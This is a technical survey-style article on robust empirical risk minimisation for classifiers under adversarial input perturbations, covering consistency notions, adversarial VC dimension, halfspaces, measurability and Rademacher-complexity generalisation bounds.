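# Robust empirical risk minimisation over perturbation sets: consistency, uniform convergence and computational hardness

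## Robust risk, robust ERM and three meanings of consistency

Robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM, is a rule for learning classifiers that must keep giving the right answer when somebody alters their inputs. It belongs to statistical learning theory and grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong after an attacker changes them slightly, often by too little for a person to notice. Faint noise added to a photograph or small stickers on a traffic sign can have this effect. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from a fixed set of classifiers, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Robust ERM picks one that minimises the number of training examples on which some allowed alteration causes a mistake. The training data are clean and the attacker alters only new inputs after training, unlike in data poisoning,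 where the attacker corrupts the training data.

### The robust loss and its minimiser

The standard formal setting comes from *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). Inputs x come from a space X, and labels y are +1 or −1. A perturbation map U assigns to each x a nonempty set U(x) of inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. For images, U(x) is usually an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, the set of all z whose pixel values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most r. The definition also allows other sets, such as a short list of rotated copies of an image, and several of the main theorems hold for any choice of nonempty sets.

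The robust loss of a classifier h on an example (x, y) is

ℓ(h; x, y) = sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The supremum is therefore 1 as soon as a single z in U(x) gets the wrong label. A classifier that errs on one point of the ball pays as much as one that errs on all of it. The correct label stays that of the original x, and the adversary chooses z knowing both h and y.

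Averaging this loss gives two quantities. The robust risk is the expectation over a fresh example from the unknown data distribution D, and the empirical robust risk is the mean over a training sample S of m examples:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h; x, y)] for (x, y) drawn from D,

R_S(h) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h; x_i, y_i), summed over i = 1, …, m.

Given a class H of classifiers, robust ERM is any rule that returns a member of H with the smallest R_S(h). Ties are common, and a theorem about robust ERM applies to every tie-breaking rule unless stated otherwise.

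If U(x) contains only x, the problem reduces to ordinary classification. If U(x) contains x and other points, the robust risk is at least as large as the ordinary error rate, and enlarging the sets never lowers it. If the perturbation sets of a positive and a negative example overlap, no classifier can have zero robust loss on both, since a point in the overlap would need both labels. A supremum over an uncountable set need not be a measurable function, and if it isn't, the expectation is undefined. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) deals with this by assuming that, for every measurable set A, the inputs whose perturbation sets intersect A form a measurable set.

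### Adversarial training as an approximation

Practitioners do not compute robust ERM exactly. They use adversarial training, which Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe as the de facto approach to training robust models. It replaces the 0-1 loss with a real-valued loss g that has useful gradients, and looks for parameters w that minimise

(1/m) · Σ max over z in U(x_i) of g(z, y_i; w).

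Training alternates between searching each U(x_i) for a damaging z, with w held fixed, and taking a gradient step on w using the examples found. The search that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of g with respect to the input and moves each coordinate by the full radius r in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of the same kind and projects the point back into the ball after each one.

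Adversarial training differs from robust ERM in more than the choice of loss. The inner search may miss the worst z and so compute too low a loss, and for a neural network the outer descent need not reach a minimum. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) accordingly treats adversarial training methods as heuristics for robust ERM. A proof that exact robust ERM is intractable therefore does not show that adversarial training must do badly on a given data set. But a theorem about every rule that outputs a member of H covers adversarial training over H, however closely it approximates the minimum.

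### A linear classifier worked through

For linear classifiers the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let h(x) be the sign of w·x, and call y(w·x) the margin of w on (x, y): it is positive when the classifier is right, and a margin of zero counts as an error. Suppose the adversary may add any vector v whose ℓp norm is at most r. The new margin is y(w·x) + y(w·v), so the adversary's whole task is to make y(w·v) as negative as possible. By Hölder's inequality |w·v| is at most ‖v‖_p · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some v attains equality. Hence

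worst margin = y(w·x) − r‖w‖_q.

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses the formula for every such norm, extending earlier work on the ℓ∞ case.

Let w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, with ℓ∞ perturbations of radius r. The ordinary margin is 3 − 1 = 2 and ‖w‖_1 = 4, so the worst margin is 2 − 4r. The classifier is robust on this example at r = 0.4, where the worst margin is 0.4, but not at r = 0.6, where it is −0.4. The worst attack lowers the first coordinate by r and raises the second by r. At r = 0.6 this gives z = (0.4, 1.6), where w·z = 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. For linear classifiers with a decreasing loss, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst attack exactly in one step, because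 the sign of the input gradient is −y times the sign of w in each coordinate.

The break-even radius here is 0.5, the margin divided by the dual norm of w. At this radius, the ball around x first touches the decision boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes robustness in the same geometric terms for classifiers in general. The break-even radius depends on the perturbation norm as well as on w. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the dual norm of w is √10, about 3.16, so the break-even radius rises to about 0.63 and the same classifier is robust on the same example at r = 0.6.

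Robust ERM can also distinguish between classifiers that have the same ordinary empirical risk. The vector (1, 1) has the same ordinary margin on this example, 2, but its ℓ1 norm is only 2, so its worst margin under ℓ∞ attack is 2 − 2r, which is 0.8 at r = 0.6. Both vectors classify x correctly, but only (1, 1) does so robustly at this radius.

By the formula, the empirical robust risk of w is the fraction of examples with y_i(w·x_i) ≤ r‖w‖_q. Evaluating it for a given w therefore takes only a few sums, with no supremum to compute, but finding the w that minimises it can be intractable without further assumptions. Real-valued losses that never increase with the margin simplify in the same way, because the largest loss over the ball is the loss at the smallest margin, as Awasthi and colleagues note. Under ℓ∞ attack, for instance, the adversarial logistic loss of one example is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x)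 + r‖w‖_1)).

### Ordinary PAC learning, as far as it is needed

Guarantees for ERM, ordinary or robust, usually follow the probably approximately correct (PAC) model. The learner receives m independent examples from D and must output, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, a classifier whose risk is at most ε above the smallest risk in H. Here ε is the accuracy and 1 − δ the confidence. The sample complexity is the smallest m that suffices for every distribution D.

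The realizable setting restricts D to distributions on which some member of H has zero risk. The agnostic setting drops that restriction and requires only that the learner's risk be close to the lowest in H. Montasser and colleagues define the robust versions of both settings by replacing risk with robust risk. Robust realizability is a stronger assumption than ordinary realizability. For example, let D put all its mass on the point (1, 1) with label +1, and let H contain only w = (3, −1). The problem is realizable in the ordinary sense, but at r = 0.6 the robust risk of w is 1. A robust agnostic guarantee would still hold, but it would be trivial and useless because the lowest robust risk in H is already 1.

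A learner is proper if it must output a member of H, and improper if it may output any function, such as a majority vote over several members of H. ERM and robust ERM are proper by definition.

Sample sizes depend on how rich H is, which is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. H shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible assignment of labels to those points. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. For example, threshold classifiers on the real line, which output +1 exactly when x ≥ t, have d = 1. They shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold labels the left point +1 and the right point −1.

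A finite VC dimension limits the number of labelings at every sample size. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma: on q points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, d) ≤ (eq/d)^d

different labelings, where C(q, j) counts the subsets of size j, e is the base of natural logarithms, and the inequality on the right needs q ≥ d ≥ 1. Thresholds meet the first bound exactly, with q + 1 labelings of q distinct points. For d = 3 and q = 100 the sum is 166,751, against roughly 1.3 × 10^30 conceivable labelings. Growth in q is polynomial where it might have been exponential, and most of the classical theory rests on that difference.

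What ERM needs from the sample is uniform convergence: with high probability, empirical and true risk are close for all members of H at once. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) sets out the textbook argument. Call a sample ε/2-representative if |R_S(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε/2 for every h in H. Let ĥ be the output of ERM and h₀ a best classifier in the class. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R_S(h₀) + ε/2 ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

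The outer inequalities follow from representativeness, and the middle one holds because ĥ minimises the empirical risk. Closeness for one fixed classifier would not be enough, because ĥ depends on the sample.

The lemma is used to prove that large samples are representative. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that R_S(h) differs from R(h) by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²) for a fixed h. For finitely many classifiers, one adds up these bounds. For an infinite class that sum is infinite, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Then only the labelings of the 2m points matter, and by the lemma there are at most (2em/d)^d of them. This count grows polynomially in m while the probability bound for each labeling decays exponentially, so their product goes to zero and uniform convergence follows.

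A sharper analysis shows that the agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which any ERM rule attains (*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences*, 2026). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) attributes this bound to chaining, a refinement of the counting argument. In the realizable setting the optimal order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, so halving ε doubles the data required, whereas in the agnostic setting it quadruples it. Realizable ERM may need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) reports that in the worst case no proper learner avoids this factor, although some improper learners do. In ordinary learning, restricting the learner to hypotheses in the class therefore increases the sample complexity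 by at most a logarithmic factor.

The chain of inequalities above also holds for robust risks, provided that uniform convergence holds for the robust loss. The counting step used to prove uniform convergence can fail, however, because the robust loss of h at x_i depends on the labels h gives to all of U(x_i), which may be infinite. A bound on the number of labelings of m sample points therefore no longer bounds the number of loss patterns. Montasser and colleagues proved that robust ERM can fail for some classes of VC dimension 1.

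### What "consistent" can mean

Learning theorists use "consistent" for three properties that are easy to confuse because robust ERM comes up in connection with each.

Sample consistency is the simplest of the three meanings. A classifier h is robustly consistent with a sample S if R_S(h) = 0, meaning that it labels every allowed perturbation of every training example correctly. This definition does not involve D. When some member of H is robustly consistent with S, robust ERM returns such a member by definition, so the computational question in the realizable setting is how to find one. For halfspaces, this means finding a w with y_i(w·x_i) > r‖w‖_q for every i. Sample consistency is also used to analyse majority votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri train many robust ERMs on random subsets of a sample, and their proof relies on the fact that a classifier trained with an example in its subset must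 label every allowed perturbation of that example correctly.

A robustly consistent classifier may still perform badly on new data. Suppose all labels are +1 and the inputs drawn from D are spread very widely. A classifier that predicts +1 inside the training examples' perturbation sets and −1 everywhere else has zero empirical robust risk but a robust risk close to 1.

Statistical consistency concerns those new data. A learning rule that outputs ĥ_m on m examples is statistically consistent if R(ĥ_m) converges to the infimum of R(h) over H as m grows. (An improper rule, such as a vote, may output a predictor outside H that beats everything in H, so for improper rules only the excess over the infimum, if any, must vanish.) PAC learnability is a stricter requirement of the same type, because one sample size must suffice for all distributions, whereas statistical consistency lets the necessary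 size depend on D. The following questions all concern convergence to the best robust risk in H, mostly in the PAC form: whether uniform convergence holds for the robust loss, whether any proper rule can succeed, what votes over several robust ERMs achieve, and how far a relaxed target helps.

Surrogate consistency is a property of a loss function, defined without reference to a sample or a class H. Let f be a real-valued function that classifies by its sign, and let φ be a surrogate loss such as the hinge loss φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). The adversarial surrogate risk of f is the expectation of the supremum of φ(y f(z)) over z in U(x). Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, call φ adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, each sequence of functions that drives this surrogate risk to its infimum also drives the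 robust 0-1 risk to its infimum. Both infima are over all measurable functions. Some authors call the corresponding property in ordinary classification "calibration", a word that has a related but different meaning in the adversarial literature.

The linear example shows why surrogate consistency needs a proof. At r = 0.4, the worst margin of w = (3, −1) is 0.4, so its robust 0-1 loss is 0 and its adversarial hinge loss is 0.6. Multiplying w by ten changes no classifications, but it raises the worst margin to 4 and lowers the hinge loss to 0. Because only the surrogate depends on the scale of f, reducing one loss does not necessarily reduce the other.

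The two notions that involve D also have different benchmarks. Statistical consistency compares the learner with the best classifier in H. Surrogate consistency uses the best classifier of any kind, a minimiser of robust risk that Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls an adversarial Bayes classifier. Writing inf_H for the smallest robust risk in the class and inf_all for the smallest over all measurable functions, one can split the excess risk of a learned classifier as

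R(ĥ) − inf_all = (R(ĥ) − inf_H) + (inf_H − inf_all).

More data can shrink the first bracket if the learning rule is statistically consistent. The choice of H fixes the second bracket, so no learner confined to H can reduce it. A surrogate's consistency guarantees nothing about either bracket when the learner minimises the surrogate over a restricted class from a finite sample.

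## What uniform convergence requires when the loss is a supremum

The classical proof of uniform convergence counts the labelings of a sample. For the robust loss, the proof must count loss patterns instead, and their number depends on the perturbation map as well as H.

### The robust loss class

Each classifier h in H gives a function that sends a labelled example (x, y) to the robust loss ℓ(h; x, y). The robust loss class is the set of these functions, one for each h. They take only the values 0 and 1, so they have a VC dimension too, with labelled examples in place of points. The loss class shatters m examples if each of the 2^m patterns of zeros and ones is the list of robust losses of some h in H. Let v be the size of the largest set of examples that it shatters. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call v the adversarial VC dimension.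 (Real-valued losses, such as the adversarial hinge loss, need other measures of richness.)

If v is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows at most (em/v)^v loss patterns on m ≥ v examples. The comparison with an imaginary second sample then works as it does for ordinary classification, and a sample of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε²

gives uniform convergence. Every robust ERM rule then comes within ε of the best robust risk in H. Cullina and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, with v·log(v/ε) in place of v, and noted that chaining improves it. In the realizable setting the order (v·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε is enough. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, writes out the proof for a related loss, which compares h(z) with the true classifier's label at z instead of with the label of x.

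*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) derives from Vapnik's general theory of learning that a finite v is also necessary for uniform convergence of the robust loss. Robust learning does not require a finite v, because some other rule may succeed where uniform convergence fails. In ordinary classification, by contrast, an infinite VC dimension rules out every learner. The usual proof takes a shattered set of d points, puts most of the probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of moderate size misses at least half of these rare points, which leaves about 2^(d/2) candidates for the true classifier. Gourdeau explains that this argument does not transfer to the robust loss because, in the realizable setting, an example (x, y) reveals the true classifier's labels on all of U(x), and a few such sets may rule out nearly every candidate.

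### Why a bound on d does not carry over

Once the labels y_1, …, y_m are fixed, labelings of the points correspond one-to-one with patterns of the ordinary loss, so the ordinary loss class has VC dimension d. The robust loss has no such correspondence, because a single loss value depends on the labels of a whole set U(x).

An example on the real line shows the effect. For every real number p, let h_p output +1 at p and −1 elsewhere. This class has d = 1, since no member labels two different points +1. Let the adversary move an input by at most 1, and take the examples x = 0 and x = 1, both with label −1. The robust loss of h_p on either example is 1 exactly when p is within distance 1 of x. The classifier therefore fails on only the first example when p = −1, only the second when p = 2, both when p = 0.5 and neither when p = 5. These four classifiers produce all four possible patterns of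 robust loss, although they all label both sample points −1.

So v is at least 2 here. It is exactly 2 because no three examples can be shattered. Positive examples cannot belong to a shattered set, since every h_p fails on all of them, and for any three negative examples on a line, an h_p that fails on the outer two also fails on the middle one.

Cullina and colleagues replace each classifier h with a "corrupted" classifier that outputs +1 at x if h is +1 on all of U(x), −1 if h is −1 on all of U(x), and a third symbol that always counts as an error if h takes both values there. The ordinary risk of the corrupted classifier equals the robust risk of h. Robust learning is therefore ordinary learning with a class of three-valued functions, and d constrains only the original two-valued functions. Cullina and colleagues, and later Montasser and colleagues, built classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily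 large v, so no function of d alone can bound v.

A bound on the number of classifiers does carry over to the robust loss. If H is finite, the loss class has at most |H| members, and shattering v examples requires 2^v members, so v ≤ log₂|H| for every perturbation map. Gourdeau gives a direct argument for the realizable setting. A classifier with robust risk of at least ε makes no robust error on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), and summing over H shows that (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(32,000,000) classifiers, so its v is at most 32 million under any perturbation map. This bound is too large to guarantee anything for a training set of a million images, so useful bounds have to use the structure of H and U.

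### Perturbation sets with finitely many points

Suppose every U(x) contains at most k points, such as k rotated copies of an image. Then m examples involve at most km points, and the labels of these points determine all m robust losses. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H produces at most (ekm/d)^d labelings of them (for km ≥ d), so there are at most that many loss patterns. If the loss class shatters v examples, it produces 2^v patterns on them, and hence

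2^v ≤ (ekv/d)^d, or equivalently v/d ≤ log₂(ek · v/d).

The left side of the second inequality grows faster in v than the right side, so for k ≥ 2, v is at most of order d·log k. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the bound as d·log k without a constant, which can only be meant as an order of magnitude, because at k = 1 it would make v zero for every class.

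When d = 10 and k = 100, the inequality holds for v = 116 and fails for every larger v, so v is at most 116. Increasing k to 10,000 raises this bound to 189, so making the perturbation sets a hundred times larger increases the bound by a factor of about 1.6. The bound is somewhat loose, since at k = 1 it gives 30 when v is exactly 10.

The logarithm matters because perturbation sets are often exponentially large. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, an adversary who can leave each pixel unchanged, or brighten or darken it by a fixed amount, has 3^784 options. The base-2 logarithm of 3^784 is about 1,243, so the inequality bounds v by roughly 1,254·d. The increase in the data required is large but still polynomial.

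The earlier bound for robust ERM depended much more heavily on k. Montasser and colleagues report that Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour had proved a sample complexity of order (d·k·log k + log(1/δ))/ε², which robust ERM attains. Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence on k to log k, up to smaller factors, with an improper rule, and left open whether robust ERM could do similarly well. The count above shows that it can, since a v of order d·log k gives it a sample complexity of order (d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε². Robust ERM cannot avoid k entirely, because it is a proper learner, and Montasser and colleagues also showed that proper learners sometimes need a factor of log k, whatever the VC dimension, whereas improper learners can avoid k altogether.

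Applying the finite bound to a fine grid over a ball doesn't bound the robust loss on the whole ball, because a classifier can be right at every grid point and wrong in between. For example, h_p has grid loss 0 but true robust loss 1 when p falls between two grid points. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) makes the grid argument work under two further conditions. The classifiers must be constant on some small ball around or near each point, and the learner is compared only with the best classifier under slightly larger perturbation sets.

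### Halfspaces

For halfspaces, the perturbation sets can be infinite without raising v. Let H consist of the classifiers sign(w·x − b) on ℝⁿ, whose VC dimension is n + 1. Let U(x) = x + B, where B is a fixed closed, convex set symmetric about the origin, such as any ℓp ball with p ≥ 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that v is at most n + 1, and exactly n + 1 if B is bounded.

Their proof starts from the worst-case margin. Write ‖w‖_* for the largest value of w·u over u in B, which is r times the dual norm of w if B is a norm ball of radius r. The classifier has robust loss 1 on (x, y) exactly when

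y(w·x − b) ≤ ‖w‖_*.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no classification, so we can scale them to make ‖w‖_* = 1. (If ‖w‖_* is 0, as for a constant classifier, we instead scale w and b up until every positive margin in the sample exceeds 1.) The robust loss is then 1 exactly when the margin is at most 1. The ordinary loss is 1 exactly when the margin is at most 0, so the adversary only raises the threshold from 0 to 1 for every example.

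Now take m examples with m > n + 1. The list of margins t = (t_1, …, t_m) depends linearly on the n + 1 numbers in (w, b), so all possible lists lie in a subspace of ℝᵐ of dimension at most n + 1. Some nonzero vector c is orthogonal to this subspace. Replacing c by −c if necessary, one may assume that its entries sum to at least 0, so at least one entry is positive. Consider the pattern with loss 0 where c_i > 0 and loss 1 elsewhere. A halfspace with this pattern would have t_i > 1 where c_i > 0 and t_i ≤ 1 elsewhere, which makes

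Σ c_i(t_i − 1) > 0.

But Σ c_i t_i is 0 by orthogonality and Σ c_i is at least 0, so the sum cannot be positive. No halfspace produces the pattern, so the loss class does not shatter the m examples.

In the other direction, halfspaces shatter some set of n + 1 points. For any bounded B, moving these points far enough apart makes the margins larger than any perturbation in B, so v does not depend on the radius.

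Robust ERM over halfspaces thus needs a sample of order (n + log(1/δ))/ε², the same order as ordinary ERM. This bound concerns the distance to the best robust risk in H, which may be much higher than the best ordinary risk. It is also a worst-case bound over distributions, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning. As Montasser and colleagues recount, Schmidt and colleagues found mixtures of two n-dimensional Gaussians on which ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least order √n/log n. This is compatible with the bound because ordinary learning needs far fewer examples on those mixtures than in the worst case.

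### Error regions and margin areas

Splitting the robust loss into two parts gives a more general condition. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) assume that x always belongs to U(x). A classifier h then has robust loss 1 on (x, y) exactly when h(x) ≠ y or h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x). They call the set of examples with h(x) ≠ y the error region of h, and the set of x with such a z its margin area. The robust risk is the probability of the union of these two sets. The margin class of H is the set of margin areas of all classifiers in H.

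Let D be the VC dimension of H plus that of the margin class. If D is finite, v is at most 2D·log D, and robust ERM succeeds with a sample of order (D·log D + log(1/δ))/ε². The bound on v again comes from counting patterns. On m examples, the number of patterns for the union is at most the number of labelings by H times the number of patterns from the margin class. This product grows no faster than a polynomial of degree D in m, so it is smaller than 2^m once m is of order D·log D.

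For a halfspace, the margin area is a slab around the boundary that widens as the adversary gets stronger. A slab is the intersection of two halfspaces, and the class of all such intersections has finite VC dimension, so halfspaces satisfy the condition. Ashtiani and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that most natural classes and perturbation maps do too. For the classes h_p on the line, the margin areas are the intervals [p − 1, p + 1]. These give at most 2m patterns on m points, and H gives at most m + 1 labelings. Since 2^m exceeds 2m(m + 1) from m = 7 onwards, v is at most 6. The true value is 2, so counting the two parts separately gives a loose bound but still shows that v is finite.

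The count has to cover the union of the error region and the margin area, because their individual probabilities do not determine the robust risk. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with seven points and two classifiers. Under one distribution, the error region and the margin area each have probability 1/3 for both classifiers. The two sets overlap completely for the first classifier, up to points of probability zero, so its robust risk is 1/3, but they overlap only in part for the second, so its robust risk is 1/2. Another distribution reverses the roles and leaves all four probabilities at 1/3, so a learner who knew these probabilities exactly still could not tell which classifier is more robust.

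This difficulty disappears in the realizable setting, because the robust risk is zero only if both probabilities are zero. The learner can therefore check the two parts separately, and it can check the margin areas with unlabelled data because they do not depend on labels. It collects about (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and a number of unlabelled examples that depends in the same way on the VC dimension of the margin class. It outputs any h that makes no mistake on the labelled examples and has no unlabelled example in its margin area. With high probability, each part contributes at most ε, so the robust risk is at most 2ε. This saves many labels if the margin class is much richer than H.

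Ashtiani and colleagues suppose that the learner knows the exact probability of every margin area. Proper learning then succeeds in the realizable setting for every H of finite VC dimension, even if its margin class has infinite VC dimension. The obstacle to proper learning for such an H is therefore that no finite sample gives reliable estimates of all the margin probabilities at once.

### Perturbations that lower v

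Stronger adversaries do not always make v larger. In the extreme case, U(x) is the whole input space X for every x. A classifier that is +1 everywhere then has robust loss 0 on positive examples and 1 on negative ones, a classifier that is −1 everywhere has the opposite losses, and every other classifier has robust loss 1 on all examples. The loss class therefore contains at most three functions, but shattering two examples requires four, so v is at most 1.

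This is true even if H contains every function from an infinite X to {−1, +1} and so has infinite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that robust learning does not require finite VC dimension. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to learn, because its label determines which constant classifier is correct. The case also shows that the margin-class condition, though sufficient, is not necessary, since D is infinite and v is at most 1.

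The drop can begin before the perturbation sets fill the space. Gourdeau considers inputs that are strings of n bits, with an adversary who may flip up to n − 1 of them, and proves that the loss class has VC dimension at most 2 for her loss. The bound also holds for the robust loss defined here if n is at least 2. The set U(x) contains every string except the one that differs from x in all n bits, so a classifier has robust loss 0 on (x, y) only if it outputs y on every string except possibly that one. A constant classifier has loss 0 on every example with its label, a classifier that differs from a constant at a single string has loss 0 on only one example, and all other classifiers never have loss 0. Given three examples, no classifier has loss 0 on exactly two of them if their labels are the same, or on all three if their labels differ. No set of three examples can therefore be shattered,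 even when the classifiers are halfspaces, whose ordinary VC dimension on n-bit strings is n + 1.

Cullina and colleagues proved that, for halfspaces on ℝⁿ, v = n + 1 − s, where s is the dimension of the largest linear subspace contained in B. For example, if the adversary can set 3 of 10 features to any value, a halfspace that gives weight to any of those 3 has robust loss 1 on every example. Only halfspaces on the other 7 features can have a lower robust loss, so v is 8 instead of 11. If the adversary controls all 10 features, v is 1.

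The value of v can also rise and then fall as the radius grows. For the classifiers h_p, v is 1 at radius 0 and 2 at radius 1. If the adversary may choose any point on the line, every h_p fails on every example, so v drops to 0.

### Measurability of the robust loss

The robust risk is defined only if the event that h gives some z in U(x) a label other than y is measurable. This event may not be measurable even when h is, because it is a union over possibly uncountably many z, and a σ-algebra (the collection of sets to which a distribution assigns probabilities) is guaranteed to be closed only under countable unions.

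Ashtiani and colleagues construct an example in which a threshold classifier on the real line has an undefined robust risk. Let f(x) be 1 if x < 1 and 0 otherwise, and let M be a non-measurable subset of (0, 1). A slight variant of their construction, with no empty perturbation sets, is U(x) = {x, x + 1} for x in M and U(x) = {x} for all other x. The classifier f labels x and x + 1 differently for every x in M, so its margin area is exactly M, and its robust risk under a uniform distribution is undefined. The failure arises because U(x) changes irregularly with x, which the finite-set bound on v does not prevent, even though every perturbation set has at most two points. Ashtiani and colleagues also give a version in which every U(x) is an open interval around x.

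One remedy, used by Ashtiani and colleagues, is to require each set U(x) to be open and the relation to be symmetric, so that z belongs to U(x) exactly when x belongs to U(z). The set of inputs from which the adversary can reach a set A is then the union of the sets U(z) over z in A. Any union of open sets is open and therefore measurable. Open balls of a fixed radius satisfy both conditions. If X is countable, as it is when a computer stores every input with finitely many bits, one can take all subsets to be measurable and the problem does not arise.

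Closed balls, the more common choice, require a weaker notion of measurability. Suppose that X is ℝⁿ, that h is Borel measurable and that the pairs (x, z) with z in U(x) form a Borel set. Then the set of inputs on which the adversary succeeds is the projection of a Borel set onto its first coordinate. This projection need not be Borel, but by a classical theorem it is universally measurable. That is, for each probability distribution, it differs from a Borel set only by a set of probability zero, so its probability is well defined.

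Uniform convergence involves a second supremum, over classifiers. It requires the largest gap between R_S(h) and R(h) over all h in H to be small, and if H is uncountable, this largest gap need not be a measurable function of the sample. Montasser and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming, in a footnote, that the robust losses are measurable and that H meets the standard mild conditions under which the tools of VC theory apply.

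Hanneke and Shaeiri assume less, because their analysis of votes over robust ERMs does not use uniform convergence of the robust loss. Besides their condition on U, they make regularity assumptions only about the rule they run. They fix one robust ERM and assume that its prediction at x is jointly measurable in the sample and x, which excludes rules that break ties pathologically. Their learner averages predictions, and they also assume that the largest and smallest values of these averages over U(x) are jointly measurable. These assumptions do not follow from a finite VC dimension, but they do not require suprema over H to be measurable. The proof fixes the sample and one damaging perturbation per example before it compares classifiers. H produces only finitely many error patterns on finitely many points, so the supremum over H is the maximum of a finite set.

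## Generalisation bounds for real-valued robust losses

Adversarial training minimises a real-valued loss such as the hinge or logistic loss, so theorists cannot count patterns of zeros and ones. They usually measure the richness of a class of real-valued functions by its Rademacher complexity instead. The resulting bounds depend mainly on the sizes of the weights and inputs and can be informative even for classes of infinite VC dimension.

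### Rademacher complexity and the contraction step

Let σ_1, …, σ_m be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity of a class G on a sample of m examples is

Rad(G) = E[ sup over g in G of (1/m) · Σ σ_i g(x_i, y_i) ],

where the expectation is over the signs. It measures how well the class can fit pure noise. A class with a single function has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern of values ±1 on the sample has complexity 1, because it always contains a function that matches the signs exactly.

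Now let R(f) and R_S(f) be the expected and the average training value of a loss between 0 and 1. By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + 2 · Rad(loss class) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The last term is only 0.018 for m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, so the gap between true and empirical risk depends almost entirely on the complexity term. The theorem also applies when the loss contains a supremum over U(x), as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) note in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They bound the robust risk using the ramp loss φ(t), which is 1 for t ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at t = γ and is 0 beyond that. The robust risk is then at most the fraction of training examples whose worst margin over U(x) is below γ, plus the other two terms of the bound.

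In ordinary classification, the next step is to remove the loss using Talagrand's contraction lemma. If φ has slope at most 1/γ, the lemma gives Rad(loss class) ≤ Rad(F)/γ, where F is the class of functions f. The labels don't appear in the bound either, because σ_i y_i is also a random sign.

The robust version of this step is incomplete. For a non-increasing φ,

sup over z in U(x) of φ(y f(z)) = φ( inf over z in U(x) of y f(z) ),

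and the lemma removes φ but leaves the infimum. It requires the loss on example i to be a function of one number, f(x_i), whereas the infimum depends on the values of f throughout U(x_i). One must therefore bound the complexity of a new class F̃, whose members send (x, y) to the infimum of y f(z) over U(x). Its complexity, Rad(F̃), is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. (Some authors use this name for the complexity of the robust losses themselves.)

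### Linear classifiers

For linear functions, the dual-norm formula gives the infimum explicitly. Let F contain the functions w·x for all w in some norm ball around 0, let ‖w‖_* be the dual of the norm that limits the attack, and let W_* be the largest value of ‖w‖_* in the class. The worst margin is y(w·x) − r‖w‖_*, so

Rad(F̃) = E[ sup over w of ( w·u − r v‖w‖_* ) ],

where u = (1/m)Σ σ_i y_i x_i and v = (1/m)Σ σ_i. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and the first part alone gives Rad(F). The second part, −r v‖w‖_*, is largest at w = 0 if v is positive and at ‖w‖_* = W_* if v is negative. Its expected supremum is therefore r W_* · E|v|/2. Since v has mean 0 and variance 1/m, E|v| is at most 1/√m, and

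Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + r W_*/(2√m).

Awasthi and colleagues gave this argument, which works for every ℓp attack. Yin and colleagues had proved the ℓ∞ case without the factor 1/2.

Let d now be the number of input coordinates instead of the VC dimension. Under ℓ∞ attack, ‖w‖_* is the ℓ1 norm. If the class limits the Euclidean norm of w to W, the ℓ1 norm can reach W√d, when all coordinates of w have the same absolute value, so the added term is at most rW√(d/m). If the class limits the ℓ1 norm to W, the added term is at most rW/√m. The sharper constant halves both bounds.

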